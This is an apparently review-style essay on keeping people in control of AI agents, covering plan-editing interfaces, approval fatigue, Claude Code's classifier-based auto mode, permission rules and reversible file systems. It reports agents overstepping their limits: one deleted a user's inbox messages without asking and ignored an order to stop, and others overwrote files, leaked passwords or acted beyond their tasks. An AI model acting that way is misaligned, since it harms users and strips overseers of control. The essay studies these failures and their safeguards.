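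Researchers who call people and AI agents a team reply that they mean a way of coordinating, and that a team can have a leader. Klein and colleagues put "team player" in quotation marks in the title of their paper. In a 2021 report, a US National Academies committee chaired by Mica Endsley kept the term "human-AI teaming" but held that people should be in charge, for ethical and practical reasons.

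The two sides agree on design more than their vocabulary suggests, since Shneiderman also wants machines that people can observe, predict and direct. They still differ over whether a machine should take the initiative and point out a problem it detects, as a good colleague would, or wait for its user, as a tool does.

*DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of initiative with a system that places several AI agents beside a shared document. The agents watch for changes, start discussions about particular passages, argue with one another and ask the user what she intends. Twenty people refined event plans with DocuTeam and with a version in which they had to start and steer the agents' discussions themselves from a side panel. Independent raters found the plans made with DocuTeam significantly more novel, relevant and specific. With DocuTeam, participants sent 46% fewer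 messages to steer the discussion and made 39% more changes to the document. Their overall mental load did not differ significantly between the two versions, since with DocuTeam they had more to read but less to organize.

The study supports letting agents raise issues, at least when an unwanted remark wastes only a few seconds. It doesn't settle the dispute over the word, because both versions presented the agents as a group of discussion partners. It also doesn't address Shneiderman's worry about responsibility, which matters more when an agent buys something than when it comments on a draft.

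### Calling a play

Sports teams coordinate quickly because the players have learned a set of plays. When the captain calls one by name, everyone knows roughly what to do. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman applied this idea to automation in Playbook, an interface they described in 2007.

The user of a Playbook system picks a named plan, which the software breaks down into smaller tasks and alternative ways of doing them. She can constrain the plan as much or as little as she likes, by setting only a goal, specifying some steps, requiring or forbidding certain actions, or setting priorities. A planning program fills in the rest and checks whether it can satisfy her constraints. For a "get me to the meeting" play, a traveller might forbid overnight flights, cap the extra fare at $400 and leave everything else open. If no route fits, she finds out before anything is booked.

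With such a system, the user decides how much to delegate each time. Miller and Parasuraman call this adaptable automation. In adaptive automation, the machine decides, perhaps taking over more work when it detects that the user is busy. This saves the user the effort of deciding, but she may then be unsure who is doing what. According to Miller and Parasuraman, delegating in less detail to a machine of a given ability generally reduces the user's workload but makes the result less predictable.

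In experiments with an early version of Playbook, people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They did better when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand than when they could do only one, though their workload rose slightly. The result fits the trade-off, but a game with a handful of plays is far simpler than a traveller's errand.

A play works because both parties already know what its name means. A general-purpose agent makes its plan after reading the request, so it and the user have no shared playbook. But it can write out the plan in plain language and let the user change it.

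### Agents that plan with their users

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built around such a plan. The agent is a research prototype from Microsoft, adapted from the five-agent system Magentic-One. A coordinating program directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files, and it treats the user as one more member of the group.

If a request is unclear, the coordinator first asks a question. It then drafts a plan that lists the steps, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit the plan directly, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan, and no step runs until she accepts it.

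During the work, the user can watch the agent's browser, pause it, take over the mouse and hand control back. In one example, an employee booking a shuttle interrupts to pick a different seat. After each action, the coordinator checks whether the step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If it needs a new plan, it must get the user's approval again. Its instructions are to ask the user for clarification, or for help when the other agents are stuck. It also asks for approval before actions that seem hard to reverse.

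When the task is done, a language model can turn the record of the work into a saved plan, which the user can edit and attach to a later request. Such a plan is similar to a play, but nobody designed it in advance. A plan saved from the cancelled flight might include giving up the first hotel night, which made sense only because the new flight arrived a day late.

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with users simulated by language models. On its own, the system correctly answered 30.3% of 162 research questions from the GAIA benchmark. With a simulated user who had extra information about each question, it correctly answered 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks.

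Part of this large gain may come from the simulated user doing the work. The extra information included a plan that a person had written for solving the same question, and the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, when the system had none. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since real people can step in at any time. But real people can also get bored, give wrong advice or lack a worked solution.

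Twelve people then used the system in hour-long sessions, working on three tasks at once. They often edited plans to add preferences, and several said that spelling out a plan was easy. Many also changed their minds once the work had begun, but the agent didn't always adapt. One participant said the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Participants rated the system as easy to use, but only 5 of the 12 agreed they would like to use it often.

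People may learn what they want only by seeing results, and Cocoa allows for this. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built it for scientists who keep their project notes in a shared document. A researcher highlights a question in her notes, and the agent proposes several plans. She picks one and assigns each step to the agent or to herself. She might leave a broad search to the agent and choose the most important papers herself.

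In Cocoa, the user can run the whole plan or one step at a time, and the agent stops at any step assigned to her. After each step, she can correct the output, for example by deleting irrelevant papers, and later steps use the corrected list. If she changes a step so much that the following ones no longer fit, Cocoa replaces them.

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface that used the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat. With Cocoa, they spent less of the session only inspecting output (34%, compared with 54% in the chat) and more of it correcting or completing steps. They did not rate Cocoa's results as significantly more useful, so although easier steering is worth having for its own sake, this experiment does not show that it led to better research.

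Most Cocoa users accepted most of what the agent proposed. Of the 86 steps they completed, users edited 28 and reassigned 15. In the laboratory, they tended to give every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week and kept more steps for themselves, such as reading closely, developing arguments and deciding what was new about an idea. A first session is therefore a poor guide to how people will later divide work with an agent, though seven volunteers are too few to show how people usually divide it.

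The traveller would probably benefit from Cocoa's approach. If the agent asked her in advance, she might say she wants the earliest arrival. When she sees that this means leaving at 5 a.m., she can change the plan before the agent looks for a hotel near the airport.

### Convincing plans that are wrong

Showing people a plan helps only if they can tell a good plan from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks of varying risk, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulated environment. The study examined how users' involvement in planning and in execution affected their trust and the results.

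Involvement helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, so the tasks turned out better. But it did not teach them when to trust the agent. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans may have misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. This is their interpretation of the trust results, so the experiment gives good evidence of misplaced trust but weaker evidence of its cause.

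Taking part also demanded a lot of mental effort, left people less confident in their decisions, and made the plan worse in some tasks. A user who changes a sound plan can introduce an error that the agent would have avoided. He et al. conclude that the amount of user involvement should depend on the task and the user. Participants could not lose real money in the simulation, which may have made them less careful or more willing to experiment.

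A plan can also be wrong for one user and right for another. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Usman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. She checks the agent's steps against the aquarium's website, finds no mistake and has it buy the tickets. At the door she has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. In the Magentic-UI study, the agent had similarly assumed that a participant looking up aquarium prices was not a Washington resident.

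The teacher's plan answered the question she had asked. She couldn't catch the error by reading the agent's steps, because they didn't show that residents and visitors paid different prices. To catch it, she needed to see the option the agent had passed over.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether seeing such options helps. They asked 48 people what they believed about a question in data analysis, showed them analyses by an AI agent, and then asked again. Some participants saw a single analysis with an extreme result, while others saw several defensible analyses with different results. Those who saw alternatives relied less on extreme results, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. Participants rarely suggested a specific alternative without such help.

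The alternatives took more mental effort to read, and showing nine of them helped little more than showing three. The traveller might therefore see her agent's chosen flight next to two others, with a note that the agent had prioritised price over sleep. But someone still has to select the alternatives. In the experiment, the agent's choices came from a set that experts had already checked, whereas the traveller's agent might overlook trains and show her only flights.

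### First-time users

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use an AI agent for the first time. Each attempted two of three tasks with two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers chose tasks they knew the agents could do, and participants generally completed them. Participants were impressed, and their average usability ratings ranged from acceptable to excellent.

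In the observations, however, at least 14 of the 31 participants ran into an operational error. Operator often froze without an error message, and many people did not realize anything was wrong. Some blamed the website, their computer or themselves. They tried rewording their requests before the interviewer had to step in. An agent that stops working without any sign plainly breaks the Basic Compact.

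People also had to guess how to give instructions. Some gave Manus only the first step, planning to add the others later, but it treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote long requests because they thought they had one chance to get it right. Several were unsure whether they could send a new message while Manus was working, although they could.

When people used Operator to make slides, it repeatedly asked them to take over and sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought it wanted her to make the slides herself, and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Neither the request nor the button made clear that Operator needed her for only a minute.

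The agents also made wrong guesses about their users. One man asked for slides about bats and got a series of pictures with little text, which would have suited someone who could talk about bats without notes. An experienced traveller got advice meant for someone going abroad for the first time. On the holiday task, many people wanted to choose flights themselves because their preferences about stops, departure times and frequent-flyer miles depended on one another in ways they found hard to explain.

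Shome and colleagues recommend that the agent and user first agree on a plan, including the tools the agent will use, what the user will have to do and what she will see at the next stage, but they did not test this. Such an agreement would probably have prevented the misunderstanding about signing in. *Plan-Then-Execute* makes it seem less likely that reading a plan would have helped beginners notice a bad assumption.

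*Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) argues that coding agents in text terminals already have much of what users need. Each action appears as readable text, in order, next to the agent's explanation. The user can edit the plan before it runs, and the prompt shows whose turn it is. De Masi sees these properties as a reason such tools have succeeded and wants designers of graphical agents to build them in.

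Clear turns would have helped the people who were afraid to interrupt Manus. The case for readable actions is weaker outside programming. Manus displayed a detailed log, but one participant couldn't tell whether "clicking element" was normal or a sign of trouble, and another complained of "non-stop spewing". De Masi reports no experiment, and coding agents may be popular partly because programmers can test code by running it.

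No one appears to have used 2026 models to repeat *Plan-Then-Execute* or the study of first-time users. Some of the problems they describe have probably become rarer. A better agent is less likely to freeze, and people who took over from Magentic-UI because it was slow or had missed part of a page would have less reason to. Better models should also write fewer bad plans, but those that remain may be harder to recognize. Greater skill also wouldn't give an agent information it lacks, such as where the schoolchildren live.

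### What the agent has on record

An agent can get some of that missing information from earlier conversations, but its user usually can't see what it has kept or is using. A researcher in the Cocoa field study wasn't sure whether the agent was drawing on his other plans when it wrote a new one. It was, but the screen didn't show this.

*Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting people edit this material directly. It notes that users can currently tell an AI system to ignore something but have difficulty checking whether it has. The paper's prototype, Contextify, displays a conversation as a map of separate messages. The user can switch a message off without deleting it, or move a side topic to its own branch, where it won't affect the main one. The AI can suggest such changes, but they take effect only if the user agrees.

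Suppose that in March the traveller told her agent to find the cheapest flights because she was paying for them herself. Her employer is paying for this trip, but the agent may still follow the old instruction. She could find the message on a map like Contextify's and switch it off if she remembered sending it, but few people will search through months of messages in an airport. If the agent displayed "choosing the cheapest fare, as you asked in March" beside the flight, she could correct it in seconds.

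## Do approval, interruption and undo keep a user in control?

When the traveller notices that her agent has made a wrong assumption, she can refuse an action before it happens, interrupt the agent while it works, or undo what it has done. All three controls existed before AI agents, and each depends on conditions that an agent may not provide.

### What each device requires

Approval before action is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The user has to be available, know what she wants, and judge the action before she sees its result. The software has to describe the action accurately, wait for her decision, then do exactly what she approved.

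Interruption is a principle of mixed-initiative design, in which Horvitz wanted users to be able to stop a service directly. To interrupt an agent, the user has to be watching and notice a problem in time, and the software has to stop when told. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking her, and did not stop when she told it to. A model may not follow a typed instruction, so a stop button is more dependable if it cuts off the agent's access to the inbox.

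An agent can leave work half done even if it stops promptly. If the traveller stops her agent after it has cancelled the old hotel but before it has booked a new one, she has no room.

Undo comes from direct manipulation, where someone who drags a file into the wrong folder can drag it back. Undo asks the least of the user's attention, because she can notice the mistake afterwards. But the software must have kept the earlier state, and anyone else involved must accept the reversal. Shneiderman's users mostly changed things on their own screens, while the trip agent deals with airlines, hotels and colleagues:

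| Action | Can the traveller undo it? |
|---|---|
| Comparing flights or drafting a message | Yes, she can discard the result |
| Holding a seat free of charge | Yes, she can let the hold lapse |
| Cancelling a hotel night | Only by booking again, if a room is left |
| Buying a nonrefundable fare | No, unless the airline makes an exception |
| Writing to colleagues | No, although she can send a correction |
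| Giving a website her passport number | No |

Most of the agent's steps belong in the first two rows, but the other four account for most of the possible harm. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through the company's public API appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions on a task would take about two that nobody can reverse. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and nearly half of them were in software engineering. An agent that books travel probably takes fewer steps, with a larger share of them irreversible.

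### From approving to interrupting

The same study found that more experienced users of Claude Code were more likely to let it act without asking them first. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could choose to have every action approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions chose this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions.

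Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counted interruptions by turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them as users gain experience. In its view, new users check each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

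The figures could also mean that many users have given up checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Interruptions would increase somewhat even if users paid no more attention, because people who have turned off approval requests can no longer object by refusing one, so they have to interrupt instead. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

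The most experienced users were also unusually active. The comparison covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. These users may have supervised differently from the start.

In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which could mean they had caught an error or had left something out of the request. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had frozen or was doing too much. Anthropic did not measure whether interruptions caught errors, or how many errors got through in uninterrupted turns. It was also studying its own product and used its own model to sort the conversations. Privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the conversations to check the sorting.

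An independent study supports both readings. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. These shares total more than 100%, so some respondents reported both.

How closely users watch an agent seems to depend on the task and the deadline. About 70% of respondents watched more closely when the work was important or risky, but one interviewee with three hours to deliver a feature said they would read nothing and ship the code if it worked. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher because the figure is self-reported. One interviewee worried about permissions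 at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

Agents can also stop themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation.

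Claude's questions are useful because the user doesn't have to be watching when a problem comes up, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop to ask them at the right moments.

### Approval fatigue and Claude Code's automatic mode

Anthropic had a commercial reason to reduce the number of approval requests, because people disliked them, and a safety reason, because they weren't working well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests and, over time, stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Some switched off the requests altogether, which left them with no protection.

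By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe and useful, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude proposed. That comparison is a little more informative, but people may reject a plan because they want something different, so it doesn't show that they were better at spotting danger.

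A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83% even early on. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

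Automatic mode replaces most of these requests with a second program. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March, and in August the company made it the default for individual and team subscriptions. As first described, it sorts actions in three steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do those that the user has specifically allowed.
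2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. A classifier, itself a language model, checks everything else, including commands, web access and changes outside the project.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those could lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

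The classifier blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers rejected 6 that it allowed. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the total only to 943, or just under 90%, so approval requests add almost no protection when the dangers are obvious and the reviewers are like these testers.

The classifier does less well when the danger depends on what the user meant. In an earlier test, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. The trip agent's reviewer would have the same difficulty, because "fix the trip" might or might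 not cover cancelling the hotel.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the independent software developer Willison (2026) agrees that repeated requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

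The figures imply that if a product asks a user to approve dozens of harmless commands, she will give little scrutiny to a dangerous one. But automatic mode shifts control over most actions from the user to a classifier. She no longer judges those actions in advance and relies on the classifier to identify the ones she would have refused.

### Supervising an agent through a day of errands

The traveller may not respond to approval requests as programmers do. In Yan's experiment, which is closer to her situation, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

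Participants used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

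| Design | Average requests per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model decides which actions to ask about | 10.0 | 54% |
| The participant sets rules | 10.9 | 40% |

Setting rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants had manually approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under this design. Yan compared whole designs rather than individual features, so the experiment doesn't show why people who had set rules approved more.

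Approval fatigue probably doesn't explain why 40% of excessive actions got through under the first design. Participants in that group took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions. They also approved some actions far more often than others. 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged whether an action sounded reasonable, rather than whether they had requested it.

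Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. The study counts $12 travel insurance as excessive because the assigned tasks didn't include it, but many travellers would welcome the suggestion. No real money was at stake, too. The result still shows that approval is a weak way to keep an agent to its original task, because a plausible request can easily widen it.

Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. The traveller may therefore feel just as much in control of an agent that lets far more through.

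### What should an approval request show?

A careful user can still approve a harmful action if the request doesn't show what the action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to computer files, such as by overwriting work, wiping drives or leaking passwords. Some reports described confirmed harm, and others a demonstrated attack or a flaw.

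Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, and a few reports had both problems. One request was for permission to run setup.py, a routine step when installing software. Approving it allowed whatever commands the file contained, which the request did not show.

Model errors contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software that connects the model to the computer contributed to 218, so it would be unfair to read the 105 reports as a count of careless users. In 28 reports, the agent lost an instruction because its software condensed the record of a long session. A traveller who types "always ask before paying" at the start of a long task could lose that protection in the same way. Public reports are not a random sample, so they can't show how often approval fails.

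In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better approval requests lead to better decisions. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four approval interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were unsafe because they would break a restriction the user had set at the start.

| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
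|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the precise details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and all earlier steps, in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence view | The same facts as the log, arranged around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

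In one task, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The consequence view quoted this restriction, listed the pending transfer and stated in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Reviewers could open the records behind that statement, and had to decide whether the transfer broke the restriction. Reviewers using the log had to find the relevant step and make the connection themselves.

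The trip agent's requests could be equally hard to judge. "Send itinerary to Anna" looks harmless unless it comes with a note that the itinerary includes Friday's job interview, which the traveller had told the agent to keep private.

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The benefit of arranging the same facts differently is less certain. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the consequence view and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for differences such as task length, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence view. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the consequence view may have made no difference or even slightly increased unsafe approvals. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers missed 7 of 30 with each interface.

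Reviewers also refuse legitimate requests. Suppose only 1 request in 100 is unsafe and people respond at the rates in this experiment. Out of 1,000 requests, a reviewer with the consequence view would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones but would also refuse about 140 legitimate ones. Real users would probably refuse less often once they learned that most requests were harmless, and would then miss more of the unsafe ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

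Informative requests also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 of them would take 55 minutes. Spending 33 seconds is reasonable before the agent buys a nonrefundable fare, but not before it opens each page.

### Making more actions reversible

The alternative is to let the agent act and make its actions easier to reverse. In the file reports where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to fix. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong.

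Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate area. The agent works as if its changes were real, while the original files stay as they were. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists what changed, so the agent can go back a step if it has damaged something. At the end, the user sees the overall changes, and only the user can decide whether to keep or discard them.

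In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent mistook the changes for part of the task, but the user could still review them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched the usual success rate of 99% and needed fewer responses from the user.

With such a system, the user makes one decision about actual results instead of many decisions about proposed commands. She still has to recognize a bad result, and the tests show only that the changes were available for review, not that a tired person would spot them. Restoring a snapshot also can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

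The trip agent can use part of this design by holding the message to the traveller's colleagues in an outbox for ten minutes, choosing a refundable fare when the extra cost is small, and booking the new hotel before cancelling the old one. These measures give the traveller time to change her mind, but some of them cost money, and the agent cannot control what the airline or hotel does.

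## Can high automation coexist with high human control?

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a system can be highly automated and still leave people firmly in control. More automation can seem to require less control, because every approval the agent requests takes some of the traveller's time. Shneiderman admits that his own textbook used to present automation and control as opposite ends of a line. He expanded the argument into a book, *Human-Centered AI*, in 2022.

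### The two axes

Shneiderman replaces the line with a square. Automation increases from left to right and human control from bottom to top, which gives four quadrants. He illustrates them with everyday examples and with four ways to give a hospital patient pain medicine:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose. | Phone cameras. The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a suitable dose and hospital staff monitor the device. |
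| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines. A drip delivers a fixed amount. | Airbags, pacemakers. A machine sets the dose from sensor readings. |

He reserves the top right for complex, poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary. Some tasks belong elsewhere. People play the piano for the pleasure of doing it well, so automating it would defeat the purpose, and nobody has time to decide whether an airbag should inflate. As engineers standardize a task's setting, as they did with elevator shafts, the computer can take over more control.

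Shneiderman also marks two danger zones at the edges of the square. One is excessive automation, and his main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Its automatic flight-control software relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention the software, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it.

Excessive human control lets people make fatal mistakes. Shneiderman's remedies are devices that block a command, such as an ignition lock that tests a driver's breath for alcohol, or a system that stops a train from taking a curve too fast. Such limits can also do harm. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022), he asks whether a car should stop its driver from going more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. This would save many lives, but it would also slow down a parent rushing an injured child to hospital.

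The diagram does not tell designers how much automation is safe. It is easier to call automation excessive after an accident than before one. Two of the three faults in the 737 MAX, the manual's omission of the software and the lack of training on it, were failures to give pilots control and don't show that the software did too much.

### Are control and automation different quantities?

Shneiderman's case for aiming at the top right has three steps:

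1. Human control and automation are different quantities, so more of one need not mean less of the other.
2. Some systems, such as phone cameras, have a lot of both.
3. Designers of consequential systems can therefore seek both, and should, because the result is more likely to be reliable, safe and trustworthy.

The bottom left of the square, where automation and control are both low, is the best evidence that they are separate dimensions. A fixed drip has hardly any automation, yet the patient can't adjust it. If control were simply whatever automation left over, the patient would have a lot of it. Sheridan and Verplank's single scale can't represent such a device.

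This shows that automation and human control are different, but not that designers can change one without affecting the other. A car's speed and fuel consumption are also different, yet driving faster on a motorway burns more fuel.

The axes also have no units, so where a system goes on them is a matter of judgment. In the 2020 paper, Shneiderman groups anti-lock brakes with airbags as highly automated devices that allow little human control, but later uses the brakes as an example of combining high automation with high control. Both descriptions make sense, because the driver can't control the pulsing of the brakes but can steer better as a result.

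Writers also place spelling tools differently. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, puts a word processor with a spell-checker at low automation and low control. Shneiderman (2021), in slides for a talk, lists spelling correction among his examples of successful designs.

### Are both high over the same decision?

A phone camera combines plenty of automation with plenty of human control, but the two mostly apply to different things. The user frames the shot, zooms and picks the moment, while the camera sets the aperture and colour balance, focuses, and compensates for shaking hands. Shneiderman describes it this way in The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), where he says designers can combine high automation "for some tasks" with human control of creative choices and matters of personal preference.

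In Shneiderman's other examples, the person and the machine also divide the decisions. A navigation app proposes routes and the driver picks one, which he calls shared control in the essay on AI-infused systems. A thermostat controls the heating from minute to minute while the homeowner sets the temperature for the day, which he calls a difference in time frames. He would also divide driving by task, leaving the route and speed to the driver and most of the parking to the car. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), which applies his framework to schoolteachers, recommends high levels of both automation and human control, with the teacher keeping control over consequential decisions.

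The second step is therefore true of whole systems. But it does not follow that automation and human control can both be high for a single decision at a given moment, which is what matters to a traveller who wants to know whether she or her agent will choose the flight.

An override comes closest to combining high automation with high human control. A phone camera normally chooses what to focus on, but the user can tap the screen to change it. This works because the screen shows the focus before she takes the picture, and waiting a second usually does no harm. At Shneiderman's 1997 debate with Maes, an autofocus camera blurred the photographs because nobody noticed the mistake in time. A traveller can override her AI agent's choice of flight only if she sees it before the agent pays. Having the agent wait an hour for her objection gives her more control over that decision, but it slows the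 booking and the seat may be gone.

Dividing decisions between a person and an automated system also works only if the decisions can be separated. The camera's choice of aperture rarely affects who is in the picture, but an agent that ranks flights by price may have determined when the traveller arrives and how much she sleeps before she sees the list. Many first-time users of agents wanted to choose their own flights for the same reason.

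The pain-medicine example also raises the question of whose control counts. In the top-left design, the patient controls the amount and timing of her doses, within safety limits. In the top-right design, she still squeezes the trigger, but software chooses the dose and staff at a hospital control centre watch over hundreds of devices. The patient has, if anything, less control than in the top-left design, so human control stays high only if the staff's control counts too. By the same reasoning, an agent's developer could claim high human control because its engineers monitor the agent, even if the traveller can do very little.

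### Control over the outcome

People care about controlling outcomes, and automation can increase that control even over a single decision. A driver with anti-lock brakes gives up control of the brake pressure but is better able to avoid an obstacle. Shneiderman makes the same point about cruise control, which helps drivers manage their speed. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reviews research on how people experience control when they work with machines. It accepts that automation takes away some of a user's control but says it also provides "more reliable and secure control over outcomes".

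Experiments give this reply some support. Wen and colleagues had people press keys to move a dot into a square. When a computer ignored key presses that would have moved the dot away from the square, people did better and felt more in control, even though the computer discarded many of their commands. A later experiment found the same effect even when participants knew the computer was helping.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which this stops. In two experiments, they asked 60 people to follow a moving target with a joystick. Participants weren't told that a computer was reducing the distance between the cursor and the target's centre by a set percentage. After each trial, they rated how much control they felt and how well they did, both out of 7.

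| Automation | Felt control, compared with none |
|---|---|
| 33% | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference |
| 95% | Lower |
| 100% | Lower |

At each of these levels, participants rated their performance higher than they did without help. Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution from the operator may be enough to preserve a sense of control.

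But people can feel in control without having much control. At 90% automation, a person who held the joystick 100 pixels from the target would see the cursor only 10 pixels from it. This felt fine because she was trying to reach the target anyway. If she had wanted to go somewhere else, the joystick would have barely worked.

A better test of control is whether the outcome would have changed if the person had wanted something different. An elevator passes this test because it goes to whichever floor the passenger selects. Getting the outcome one wants is a poor test because it can happen without control. Suppose an AI agent books the cheapest flight for everyone. A traveller who wanted the cheapest flight would be satisfied and might feel in control, but the agent would have booked the same flight if she had cared more about sleep than price.

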